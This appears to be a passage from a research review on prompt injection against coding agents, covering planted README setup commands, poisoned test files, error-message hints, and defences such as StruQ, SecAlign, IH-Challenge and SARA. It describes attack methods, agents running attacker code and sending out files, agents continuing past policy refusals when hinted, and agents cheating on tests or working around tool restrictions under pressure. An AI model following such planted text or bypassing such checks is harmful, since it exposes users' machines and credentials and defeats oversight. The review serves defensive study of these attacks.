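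Even if this training clearly made models trust issue text, that trust might not extend to the planted command in the setup README. In issue-to-patch training, the developers have normally installed the project's libraries already, so the model gets little practice at following setup instructions. What it learns may also not carry over well to other settings, since the Qwen team found that models trained on examples from one harness did not transfer strongly to others. The Qwen team also trains models to build the environments used in issue-to-patch training, which is closer to the setup example. Such a model has to find out what a project needs and install it, and it succeeds when the tests run, even if some of the commands it used were unsafe.

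## Does the drive to finish a task make agents obey setup instructions?

When a step fails, an agent often looks for another way to continue, and many agents will try a workaround suggested by a line of text. It is less clear that this explains why they obey planted setup instructions. Agents have refused an installation that only an error message suggested, yet accepted untrusted packages named in a project's own files. That pattern fits deference to documentation better than a drive to finish.

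### What the two explanations predict

Suppose in the setup example the tests won't run, and the README's second command looks like the missing step. Under the task-completion hypothesis, the agent runs the command because it seems likely to help finish the task. An agent that defers to authority runs it because the project's documentation lists it, and would run it even if the tests already worked.

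| Change to the example | Drive to finish predicts | Deference predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The project already works without the planted command | Agent obeys less | Little change |
| The command is in an error message, not the README | Little change | Agent obeys less |
| The README's instruction has nothing to do with the task | Agent ignores it | Agent may still follow it |

The second row is the weakest test. A README is usually a better guide to a project than a stray message, so a stuck agent has reason to follow it simply to finish the task. Agents may even trust READMEs because following them normally gets projects running. If so, the two explanations partly overlap.

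### Poisoned test and configuration files

*Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how an agent's task affects its exposure to a poisoned repository. Its benchmark, CIPR (Coding In Poisoned Repos), uses 20 popular projects in Python, JavaScript, C and Java. The researchers planted code in each project that would send a file from the machine to an outside server, then gave Codex, running GPT-5.4, one of four tasks. Combining the projects and tasks with four styles of request, three sets of extra guidance and two ways of hiding the code produced 1,920 runs.

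The researchers counted an attack as successful if their server received the file. A language model read the log of each run and judged whether the agent had warned the user.

| Task | Attack succeeded | Agent warned the user | Task completed | Completed with no successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% | 68.7% | 34.9% |
| Install and run the project | 24.9% | 34.9% | 73.4% | 50.0% |
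| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% | 45.8% | 36.7% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% | 48.3% | 44.7% |

The attack worked about five times as often when the agent ran tests as when it fixed a bug. The wording of the requests may have contributed, since the standard testing request was to run the tests "and make sure they pass", which encourages the agent to keep trying. In one project, the agent read the poisoned test file, assumed it was an ordinary part of the tests, and kept making fixes and rerunning the tests. When asked to install the same project, it noticed the suspicious part of the poisoned configuration file and warned the user before running anything.

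Zhu and colleagues infer that an agent checks files during setup but runs them without checking during testing. This is plausible, but the poisoned file was a configuration file in the setup task and a test file in the testing task, so the kind of file could also explain the difference.

A bigger problem for the hypothesis is that the agent had no instruction to obey. Build tools and test runners execute these files as part of the task, so an agent that ignored every sentence in the repository could still have run the planted code. The results partly measure how often agents run code they haven't read. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the bug and feature tasks were safer because the agent had less reason to run the poisoned files.

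Their figures allow a rough estimate of how many successful attacks involved code the agent had not read. Without extra guidance, the agent opened the poisoned file in 86.4% of setup runs and 72.3% of testing runs. When it opened the file, the attack succeeded in 26.4% of setup runs and 51.3% of testing runs. Combined with the overall success rates, these figures imply that the agent never opened the file in 11 of the 48 successful attacks during setup and 12 of the 71 during testing. It did open the file in the other successful attacks, about four fifths of the total, but in half of all runs the file contained only a call to a script elsewhere in the repository.

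*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) has a similar limitation. In several of its tasks, the user asks the agent to follow a README, and the attack succeeds if the agent runs a script named there without reviewing its code. Those tasks do involve obeying prose, but at the user's explicit request.

### Security rules and vague requests

One set of extra guidance in CIPR included security rules, such as a ban on executing unverified code. With these rules, the agent warned the user in 14.8% of runs, compared with 10.5% without any guidance. But the attack success rate hardly changed, at 22.3% with the rules and 22.6% without guidance. Zhu and colleagues explain that the agent often gave the warning during or after the attack.

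Attacks succeeded 20.5% of the time with very short, indirect requests, compared with 25.8% with the standard wording. After adjusting for the task and the guidance, the odds of a successful attack were 29% lower with the short requests. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 49% lower, and the researchers tested three styles, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The paper gives two conflicting reasons for the drop. The first is that a vague request makes the agent explore the project more thoroughly and come across the poisoned files. The second is that the agent does less work. In one example, the agent made 37 tool calls and ran two test commands after a terse request, and stopped before reaching the poisoned tests. After the standard request, it made 52 calls and ran six test commands.

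The totals fit the second reason better. Terse requests produced slightly fewer warnings, and the agent completed 54.7% of tasks instead of 62.3%. An agent that stops early runs less of an attacker's code, even if it is no more suspicious. This gives the task-completion hypothesis some indirect support, since persistence increases exposure, but it doesn't show that persistence makes an agent more obedient.

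Running tests was also the riskiest task for the other agents Zhu and colleagues tried. GPT-5.4 ran the attacker's code in 44.7% of testing runs in Codex but only 13.1% in OpenCode. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers call the most resistant, had a rate of 12.2%. However, an appendix lists no completed tasks in 610 Claude Code runs, which suggests that the agent left a lot of work unfinished or that the scoring was faulty.

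### An error with a documented fix

The demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN team fits the hypothesis more closely, because the agent hit an obstacle and the text contained a way past it. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) describe asking Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. It installed the requirements and tried to use the program, which stopped with an error that named a setup command. Claude Code ran the command, which triggered the attack.

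Someone who read the project's setup script carefully could have seen that it fetched something and executed it, but not what that would be.

Hall and Engelbrecht interpret this as routine error recovery, and write that Claude Code "decided to fix an error". But the project's setup notes listed the same command as a required first step, so following the documentation explains the outcome equally well. The order of events slightly favours their interpretation, since by their account Claude Code tried the program first and ran the documented command only after the error. They don't report how many times they tried the attack, so this order may not be typical.

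### Advice that appears only in an error message

In one of Bagmar and Saraf's scenarios, an error message in the project's code suggested installing a package that the README and dependency files never mentioned. The agents refused to install it in all 90 runs, ten for each of nine combinations of harness and model. They were much less careful with instructions in the project's own setup files. They caught the problem in 30 of 90 runs when the README directed them to an untrusted outside package server, and in 25 of 90 when a dependency file did.

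This is the best evidence for deference. Bagmar and Saraf conclude that models are suspicious of installation advice in program output but not in files that look trustworthy. The agents' explanations support this conclusion, since the agents noted that the package was missing from the project's declared requirements.

However, refusing to install the package barely hindered the agents in this scenario. The project already contained a working stand-in for the supposedly missing component, and with Codex the error often never appeared. An agent with no other way to run the project might have been more willing to install the package, so the result doesn't rule out the task-completion hypothesis.

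Patel and Pai (2026), in *VATS*, found the opposite tendency. They put an instruction to send private project data to an outside address in either a tool's error message or a successful result. Average compliance across four models was 50% for the error message and 16.7% for the successful results.

Those averages rest on very few trials. Two models ignored the instruction in successful results but followed it in the error message. GPT-5.5 refused in both places, and Qwen3-Coder followed the instruction only in some of the successful results. Patel and Pai then varied the error message and kept the most effective versions, until at least one version worked on every model. This shows that an attacker can find a wording that works, but not that error messages are generally more persuasive than successful results.

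They suggest that an error message has implicit authority and puts the model into a "corrective reasoning mode", although they call the existence of such a mode speculative. This explanation combines deference with the drive to finish. But in their results, models that complied abandoned the user's original task 80% of the time, and a model that obeyed in order to finish the task should have returned to it. The scoring covered only single responses, so some models might have returned to the task later.

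The same messages never worked in Gemini CLI or Codex. Both agents flagged the instruction as an attempt to steal data, and both had another way to search the code when the attacker's search tool failed. The fallback fits the task-completion hypothesis, because an agent that has one needs the attacker's advice less. But recognizing the attempted theft might have been enough to stop them anyway.

### Hints after a failed step

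*From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on what agents do after a failure. In 43 scenarios, mostly office and cloud-computing tasks, the agent's first tool call failed and a second tool could achieve the same result. The researchers varied the stated reason for the failure and whether a sentence hinted at the second tool. The hints were honest advice, with no attacker involved.

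The table shows the range across nine models, on everyday requests, of how often they went on to achieve the result with the second tool:

| Stated reason for the failure | No hint | Hint in the failure message |
|---|---|---|
| Technical fault | 17% to 67% | 43% to 99% |
| Policy forbids the action | 3% to 30% | 3% to 100% |

The hint made all nine models continue more often after a technical fault, when continuing is the right thing to do. A hint also sharply raised the rate of continuing in seven of the nine after a policy refusal, when the agent should stop.

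The wording of the hint had little effect. In a follow-up with four models, replacing a neutral hint with a firm recommendation changed how often agents continued after a refusal by at most five percentage points. For one model, just naming the other tool worked nearly as well. In a small test with real software, gpt-4o-mini continued after a refusal in nine of ten runs with a hint and in none without one. In all nine, it used a tool other than the one the hint named. Lian and colleagues conclude that the hint worked by showing the agent that the goal was still reachable. An agent deferring to the hint would presumably have used the tool it named.

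This result supports the task-completion hypothesis better than any of the attacks on repositories do. It also contrasts with Kao and colleagues' README experiment, where direct commands worked best. Wording may matter more in a setup guide, whereas after a failure an agent may act on any hint about how to continue.

The experiment is limited as evidence about setup instructions. It used mostly small, cheap models. The first step also failed in every run, so the experiment shows that hints affect agents that have just failed, but not whether the same hints would have had less effect if nothing had gone wrong.

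Harnesses can also encourage agents to recover from errors. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports that agents often apologized after a failed tool call instead of trying again. The paper's harness therefore matches common errors to prepared recovery instructions, fills in details such as the error message, and inserts the result as a system message just before the model's next turn. This should make an agent more persistent, but it could also put text from an attacker's error message into a system message.

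### Deadlines and repeated failure

Experiments on pressure have mostly studied misbehaviour other than obeying setup instructions. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave agents coding tasks with one test that contradicted the specification, and measured whether they cheated on the tests under three conditions: no pressure, repeated failure and a threat of shutdown. *PropensityBench* (2025) adds deadlines and five other kinds of pressure to agents' tasks. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) proposes that deadlines, tight budgets and unreliable tools lead agents to put the task ahead of safety rules.

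These designs concern rules that agents break on their own initiative. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) likewise describes Claude working around restrictions, such as limits in its tool for fetching web pages, though the real-world impact was minimal. An agent determined to finish might also take a shortcut planted in the README, but it might instead ignore the README and invent its own.

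A direct test would break the build in half the runs and put the same harmless, recordable command in either the README or an error message. The command would have to fix the broken build, so that following it helped finish the task. If breaking the build raised compliance in both places, the drive to finish would be contributing to it. If compliance was high for the README and low for the error message whether or not the build was broken, deference would be the better explanation. The persistence lines in the system prompt would need to stay the same in every run.

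### Would a competent developer run the same commands?

A competent developer might also run the commands in a README, in which case the agents' behavior needs no special explanation. Bagmar and Saraf did not test people, so their experiments can't show that agents are worse. They cite evidence that people make similar mistakes. One misspelling of a popular Python package's name appears in more than 960 dependency files on GitHub, and an earlier researcher counted 45,334 installations of deliberately misspelled packages in two weeks. In a study of 117,062 dependency changes, agents' pull requests chose versions with known vulnerabilities 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people's.

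The objection is largely right for routine steps, since running a normal-looking README command isn't a sign of an excessive drive to finish. A developer would also have had trouble spotting the attack in the 0DIN demonstration without reading the setup script.

But agents can often recognise the danger even when they fail to check for it. In one of Bagmar and Saraf's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 installed a malicious package in all ten runs. When the user then casually asked for a security review, it identified the package in all ten, but the harmful code had already run. Claude Opus 4.8 refused during setup in all ten of its runs. In the transcripts where it refused this attack, it had unpacked the package and read the code before installing anything. Few developers would do this for every package, but an agent can do it quickly, so matching a competent developer may be too low a standard.

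Developers also tend to glance at a command before pressing Enter, but an agent running without approvals has no such pause. When Bagmar and Saraf moved Opus 4.8 from Claude Code to GitHub's Copilot CLI, using the same repository, its detection rate fell from 10 of 10 runs to 9 of 30. They attribute the difference to Claude Code's checkpoint before each command, which gives the model a chance to act on any warning signs it has found. The checkpoint doesn't help with every attack, though. When the untrusted server had an outside web address, Sonnet 4.6 caught the attack in all ten runs in Copilot CLI and in none in Claude Code.

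## Can agents be trained to distrust repository text and still follow project conventions?

Training can make a model ignore most obvious planted instructions without making it much less useful. Nobody seems to have shown that a model trained this way still follows a project's conventions, because existing studies test attacks and conventions separately. The main training methods teach a model to judge an instruction by where it came from, or by whether it conflicts with a higher-priority one. Neither test reliably separates a style rule from a harmful setup step in the same README.

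### Two rates, measured together

The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Convention adherence is how reliably the agent follows a project's legitimate rules on style, testing and contribution, most simply measured as the share of applicable rules it follows. An agent can get a perfect score on the first measure by ignoring all repository text, or on the second by following all of it.

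In this invented example, four agents each work in 100 repositories. Every repository contains one planted command and two conventions that an agent could learn only from the project's documentation.

| Agent (invented numbers) | Attacks carried out, of 100 | Conventions followed, of 200 | Adherence minus attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows all repository text | 100 | 200 | 0 points |
| Ignores all repository text | 0 | 0 | 0 points |
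| Follows half of it at random | 50 | 100 | 0 points |
| Usually tells the two apart | 5 | 180 | 85 points |

The agent that ignores everything would get a perfect score on a security test, but maintainers would reject its work. Making an agent more suspicious of all text only moves it from the first row towards the second. The difference in the last column, known as Youden's index, stays at zero unless the agent treats planted commands and conventions differently. It must be zero for Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's pair of indistinguishable situations, because the agent acts with the same probability in both.

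The difference doesn't replace the two rates, because a stolen key usually costs far more than a missing changelog entry.

### What conventions demand

*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-CC, a benchmark that tests whether correct patches also meet a project's contribution policies. A language model extracted 1,759 rules from the developer documentation of 12 projects, and the researchers kept the 823 that were mandatory, within a contributor's control and checkable by a program. For each of these, the model wrote a short function that checks whether the rule applied in a given run and whether the agent followed it. For example, SymPy requires the first line of a commit message to be at most 71 characters, so the function measures that line in every commit the agent makes.

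The agents attempted 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, but also had to commit their work and write a pull request. Four models each ran in two harnesses and under two conditions. In one, the prompt gave the address of the project's documentation and told the agent to consult it. In the other, a local file contained all the rules. The figures below are averages over the eight combinations of model and harness:

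| | Agent had to look up the rules | Rules in a local file |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent retrieved or opened the rules | 12.6% | 91.6% |
| Applicable rules followed | 56.9% | 65.7% |
| Patches that passed the project's tests | 82.8% | 82.2% |

Agents broke 43.1% of the applicable rules when they had to look them up, and about a third even when the rules were in a local file. They did worst on policies about AI-assisted contributions, such as disclosing which AI tools they had used. They followed 15% to 21% of those policies when they had to look them up and 27% to 31% when they had the file.

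An agent trained to ignore a project's documentation could still do fairly well on SWE-CC, so these scores are an imperfect measure of trust in documentation. In the first column, agents followed more than half the rules although they had retrieved no policy text in seven runs out of eight. They must have met many of the rules out of habit or by copying the surrounding code. Adherence to rules on language and framework style was about 84% without the file and 85% to 86% with it.

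Rules that differ between projects would make a better test. Django requires an issue number in the commit message and Flask prohibits one, so an agent that treats issue numbers the same way in both projects will break one of the rules.

The 43.1% is also less exact than it looks. Two reviewers accepted 87.2% of a sample of 150 checking functions, and Dang and colleagues list 64% of all the functions as only approximating the rule being checked.

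### Finding the conventions

An agent also has to work out which conventions exist and where they apply. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, built a tool called RepoNorm that does this before any task begins. It records each convention as

n = (r, s, c, e)

where r is the rule, s is the set of files it governs, c is the condition that activates it and e is any exception. Some rules come from documentation and configuration files. The tool infers others from patterns in the code, then looks for counterexamples. In Jinja, a Python library for templates, several filters return a special "undefined" value when their input is empty. RepoNorm's working example starts with the hypothesis that all filters that reduce a sequence to one value do this. Two counterexamples then narrow the rule to filters that select an element.

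The researchers tested three models on 121 tasks from six Python projects, with and without RepoNorm's guidance. Contribution rules cover things like tests, changelogs and documentation.

| Model | Contribution rules followed, without → with | Tasks that passed all tests and all rules, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.8% → 49.2% | 4 → 10 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 32.2% → 43.4% | 3 → 6 |
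| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.3% → 33.3% | 1 → 2 |

The gains in the middle column are statistically reliable, but those in the last column are not. Compliance with rules about the code's behaviour hardly changed, because the models already followed 88% to 96% of them.

In a sample of 300 rules that RepoNorm accepted, 86% were correct in every detail. But the accepted rules fully covered only 22% of the conventions the researchers identified as relevant to the tasks. A more permissive automated review raised full coverage to 52.5% but lowered precision to 75%. So even without an attacker, accepting more of a repository's apparent conventions means accepting more mistakes.

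RepoNorm checks whether the repository supports a rule, not whether the rule is safe or who wrote it, so this kind of verification can't be relied on as a defence. The planted command in the setup example is in the README, so it would pass a check of the quotation. RepoNorm can mark risky entries as reference material instead of guidance, which might catch the command. If it didn't, the agent would receive the attacker's line as a verified norm. RepoNorm sometimes consults Git history too, but its rules don't allow it to reject anything based on history alone.

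### Training models to ignore instructions in data

The earliest of the main training methods assumes that outside text should never contain instructions. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, combined special formatting with a modified form of instruction tuning:

1. Software puts the trusted instruction and the outside data in separate parts of the input, divided by reserved tokens, and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data.
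2. Half the training examples stay unchanged. In the rest, wherever there is a data part, the researchers add an instruction borrowed from another example. Half of these additions also include a fake reply, so that the original task appears to be finished.
3. The model learns to produce the answer to the trusted instruction, as if the added one weren't there.

Training minimises −log p(y₊ | x), where x is the input with the added instruction and y₊ is the right answer. On two small open models, this training cut the success rate of every handwritten attack to 2% or less, and general usefulness fell by at most about one percentage point.

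Attackers who adapted did much better. One attack, GCG, uses the model's own gradients to search for a string of characters that makes the injection work. It still succeeded 58% of the time against the defended Llama model, down from 97%.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argued that StruQ shows the model what to say but never what to avoid. They added the answer to the injected instruction, y₋, as an example of a bad response, and trained the model to prefer one to the other:

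L = −log σ( β log[π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log[π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the original, σ is the logistic function and β controls the weight given to the comparison with the original. The loss falls as the model makes the good answer more likely and the bad one less likely, relative to the original. On Llama 3 8B, the best optimised attack succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 45% against StruQ, and the model's score on a general test of usefulness didn't fall.

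That result was too optimistic. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tested the released models on more varied tasks, and the GCG attack reached success scores of 0.72 against SecAlign on one of two benchmarks and above 0.80 against StruQ on both.

The loss of usefulness had also gone unnoticed, because the original tests didn't involve agents. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained larger models and found that they could become nearly useless as agents. SecAlign had always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent's input, the last instruction is often the user's request, and the model sometimes gave an empty reply to it.

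The fix was to put about half of the injections at the start of the data. The results below are for Llama 3.3 70B on AgentDojo. Both trained versions used answers that the original model had written itself:

| Version | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 14.7% | 59.8% | 43.4% |
| Injections always at the end | 0% | 15.5% | 14.9% |
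| Injections at the start or the end | 1.9% | 84.5% | 79.5% |

The middle row shows a real version of the invented agent that ignores everything. It has the best security score but can do almost none of its work. The last row shows that most of this loss was avoidable, because it came from a flaw in the training data rather than a conflict between security and usefulness.

This method would make it harder to keep agents following project conventions. In every training example that contains an attack, the right response is to ignore the instruction in the data. A model that learned this perfectly would ignore a planted command in a README, but also a request that contributors use pytest for new tests. AgentDojo wouldn't reveal the problem because its tasks don't involve project conventions.

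### Reinforcement learning on conflicts

OpenAI's more recent approach trains a model to ignore only instructions that conflict with higher-ranking ones. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the goal with sets. Let B₀ be all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions from role i, starting with the system and continuing through the developer and the user to tools. Then

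Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The model should therefore follow a lower-ranking instruction whenever it is compatible with all higher-ranking ones. It would normally follow a README's rule on naming test files, so this objective preserves project conventions much better than StruQ's or SecAlign's.

Each training task contains a simple high-ranking instruction, such as never revealing a certain PIN, and a short program that checks whether a response obeyed it. A second model then writes a lower-ranking message meant to make the model being trained break that instruction. It tests the message on that model and revises it based on the result, within a fixed budget. The model being trained produces several responses to the final version, and reinforcement learning rewards those that pass the check. The attacks get harder as training goes on because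 the second model always targets the current version of the model being trained.

Some tasks reward the model for complying with harmless requests that look forbidden. For example, the system message might give a password and state that it isn't confidential. When the researchers left these tasks out, helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. Average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, so anyone comparing the models on security alone would have chosen the worse one.

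Training GPT-5-Mini on the full set raised its average robustness over 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score on an internal test of prompt injection against agents rose from 44% to 100%. The drawbacks were fairly small. Graders preferred its answers to those of an older model, o1, in 66% of chats, down from 71%, and a measure of how much users like its style fell from 46% to 40%.

Guo and colleagues also tested the defence against attackers who adapt, which makes these results more informative than most. They recruited 127 people and offered a bounty, usually about $510, for each combination of model and task type, split among those who succeeded. The attackers succeeded 36.2% of the time against the original model, 11.7% against the trained one, and 7.1% when the trained model's output also had to pass a check by a second copy. An attacking model trained by reinforcement learning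 against a frozen copy of the defended model also kept improving. The defence makes attacks harder, but a persistent attacker can still find some that work.

*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) similarly trains models on both compatible and conflicting pairs of system and user instructions, but it doesn't cover text that an agent reads in a file.

The setup example shows a problem with how the goal is defined. The user asked the agent to set up the project, and running the planted command appears compatible with that request, so under the formula the model should run it. OpenAI's Model Spec is stricter because it gives tool output no authority unless someone delegates it, but "set up this project" does delegate some. The training tasks mostly involve banned words, secret numbers and output formats, so they give the model little practice at judging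 how far a delegation goes.

### A style rule and a harmful command in the same file

None of these methods would reliably handle a README that contains a style rule and a harmful command:

| Method | What decides whether the model follows a line | Style rule | Harmful command that looks like setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ and SecAlign | Whether the line is in the data part | Ignored | Ignored |
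| IH-Challenge | Whether it conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction | Followed | Followed, unless the model sees a conflict |
| RepoNorm, which involves no training | Whether the repository supports it | Followed, if the tool finds it | Possibly followed |

Nobody has run this test, so these outcomes are inferred from each design. Read literally, the IH-Challenge formula also treats everything from one role as a single set. If one line in a README contradicted the user, no response could satisfy both the user and the whole set, so the formula would drop the style rule along with the contradictory line. Guo and colleagues surely intend to drop only the conflicting instructions, as they do in the paper's text.

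A defence against role spoofing, such as the detector built by Edelman and colleagues, wouldn't distinguish the two lines either, because neither is disguised as a message from the user.

The style rule and the planted command differ in what the agent does when it follows them. Following the style rule changes the text of a file that the user will probably review, while following the planted command downloads a program and runs it immediately.

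### Limits by type of action

A harness could use this difference to limit what repository text can authorise. One possible scheme is:

| Type of action | What has to authorise it | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing names, layout and wording in code or commits | Repository text, within a task that the user set | A "convention" can weaken the code's security |
| Running the project's tests or formatters in a sandbox | The user's request | The attacker may have written the tests |
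| Installing a package | The user's request and a check of the package's name and source | A malicious package can pass the check |
| Sending data out, using credentials or running a downloaded program | The user's explicit approval | The user may approve without reading |

SWE-CC's data suggest that such limits would leave most conventions intact. Only 73 of its 823 rules, such as running the tests before committing, need evidence of what the agent did along the way. The programs check the rest from the results. But those 73 rules apply often, and in runs where the patch worked, 50.3% of the violations occurred during the agent's work rather than in the finished contribution. A harness that stopped agents from running commands on a project's advice would probably cause more of these violations.

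The first row of the scheme is not entirely safe. In the experiment by Trad and colleagues, requirements written to look like routine maintenance led models to add security holes. An attacker could phrase such a requirement as a coding convention.

### SARA

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) develops a related idea into a working system called SARA, which is based on the distinction between what prompts an action and what authorises it. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent has to search for the file and take its identifier from a tool's output. If the same output contains a request to copy in an outside address, that request may prompt the agent to add the address but doesn't authorise it to do so.

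SARA sits between the agent and its tools and works in four steps:

1. It turns the user's request into a list of permitted effects, operations and targets.
2. A separate model call examines each tool output on its own. If the output urges an action, SARA records the action and its details. It doesn't decide whether the text is malicious.
3. Once any output has urged an action, SARA reviews every later call that would change or send something. It lets most reading and searching through.
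4. A reviewed call runs only if it fits the user's goal, follows from earlier authorised steps, and has an acceptable source for every argument.

An address that first appeared in an outside instruction is acceptable only if the user's request independently supports it. Seeing it again later in the session doesn't count as support.

The paper tests SARA on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, whose tasks depend more on information found along the way. AgentDyn includes GitHub tasks, but the main results combine them with shopping and daily-life tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on AgentDyn, SARA compares with three of the alternatives as follows:

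| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 58.8% | 30.9% |
| Spotlighting, which marks outside text | 75.2% | 64.9% | 23.0% |
| CaMeL, which keeps outside data from controlling the plan | 49.4% | 53.3% | 0.2% |
| SARA | 67.1% | 64.9% | 0.6% |

SARA blocks nearly as many attacks as CaMeL and preserves much more of the agent's usefulness, though it still reduces usefulness by about 12 percentage points when there is no attack. In a test with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, it also slightly more than doubled the amount of text the models had to process. Removing SARA's check on arguments raised attack success with GPT-4o-mini from 0.2% to 2.7%, but it also raised the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 56.0% to 59.1%.

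The attacks used four fixed styles of wording, and none adapted to SARA. The paper also excludes cases where the user tells the agent to follow any instructions in an outside text.

The request "Set up this project" comes close to that excluded case. SARA would probably reject the planted command because its web address comes from the README, not the user. The same rule, applied strictly, would also reject the maintainers' first command if it names the libraries to install, since the user didn't name those either. SARA could avoid this by treating the request as permission to install anything the README lists, but then, like CapScope, it would let in a malicious package.

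The system works better for ordinary coding tasks. When the user asks for a bug fix, a style rule in the contributing guide affects how the agent writes code it already has permission to write. Nothing in the request would support an instruction to send a file elsewhere.

### Checking who wrote the text

A harness could also check who wrote a piece of text before letting the agent follow instructions in it. Git alone isn't enough for this, because whoever makes a commit chooses the name and email address it records, and nothing verifies them unless the author signs the commit. Hosting sites such as GitHub record which account submitted a change, and a project there can require a maintainer's approval for changes to certain files. The harness could then take conventions from the approved versions of those files and treat everything else as information only.

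Code should make this check, because models are unreliable at it, as Choi and colleagues' experiments with comments from a supposed maintainer showed.

Authorship is only one of the three tests of authority, so an instruction from a maintainer would still have to fit what the user asked for. Checking authorship also helps some users much more than others. A maintainer who runs an agent on incoming issues knows which accounts to trust, but a visitor setting up an unfamiliar project doesn't. If the project's owner is the attacker, the planted command will pass the check because the owner did write it.

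### How far could training go?

There are good reasons to be optimistic that agents can be trained to resist ordinary injections and still follow project conventions. The worst losses of usefulness came from mistakes in the training data that researchers then found and fixed. Current agents also seem far from the point where they could become more secure only by following conventions less. Among current models, gpt-5.6-luna comes closest to having been measured on both. It carried out 8 of 43 real attacks in Nakibly and Babo's replay, and it followed only 52% to 55% of the applicable rules in SWE-CC when it had to look them up. The two studies used different harnesses and tasks, so these figures don't describe one agent, but they suggest that a model can do poorly on both measures and so has room to improve on both.

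SWE-CC also suggests a way to reduce the conflict. When gpt-5.6-luna received the rules in a local file, its adherence to them rose by 12 to 16 percentage points, while the share of patches that passed the tests fell by less than two points. A project could put its conventions in one short file, the user could approve that version, and the agent could refuse instructions from any other repository text. The agent would then need much less judgement about the rest of the repository.

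Setup instructions are a reason to doubt that training can solve this problem. Many companies install packages from a private server, but an attacker can also use a private server to deliver malware. The legitimate and malicious instructions can be identical except for the server's address, and no amount of training on text will teach the model who controls that address. An attacker who knows how a model was trained can also write the malicious instruction to resemble those the model learned to accept.

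Further training will probably teach agents to ignore most blatant injected instructions while following project conventions as well as they do now, or better. To install and run outside code safely, an agent will still need either evidence from outside the repository text, such as a check on the package, or a harness that limits the damage the code can do.

### A study that would measure both

A useful study would measure how often agents follow project conventions and how often they follow planted instructions, in the same runs and with both in the same files. Each convention should have two opposite versions, to show whether the agent is following the text or acting from habit. For example, one copy of a project could require an issue number in the commit message and another could forbid it. Only an agent that follows the file will change its behaviour between the copies.

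Each planted instruction should have a legitimate counterpart with the same wording and position, differing only in a fact the agent could check, such as whether the package server belongs to the project. Following the harmful version would only leave a record. Some planted instructions should also be blatant, because a defence may stop those and miss the disguised ones.

The researchers would run the same model before and after each kind of training, with and without limits by type of action, and keep the system prompt and approval settings fixed. They would need to count the agent's questions to the user separately, since it should ask about a suspicious server but not about every install command. Attackers should then get a fixed budget to revise their text against each version.

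Detecting a fall in adherence from 65% to 60% with 80% power would take nearly 1,500 independent decisions per version. An average SWE-CC run involves about 23 applicable rules, but decisions within a run are correlated, so the study would need far more than about 65 runs per version (1,500 / 23).

Training would have taught the agent to check whether instructions are legitimate if it followed the harmful ones less often but their legitimate counterparts as often as before. An equal drop in both would mean the agent had only become more suspicious.
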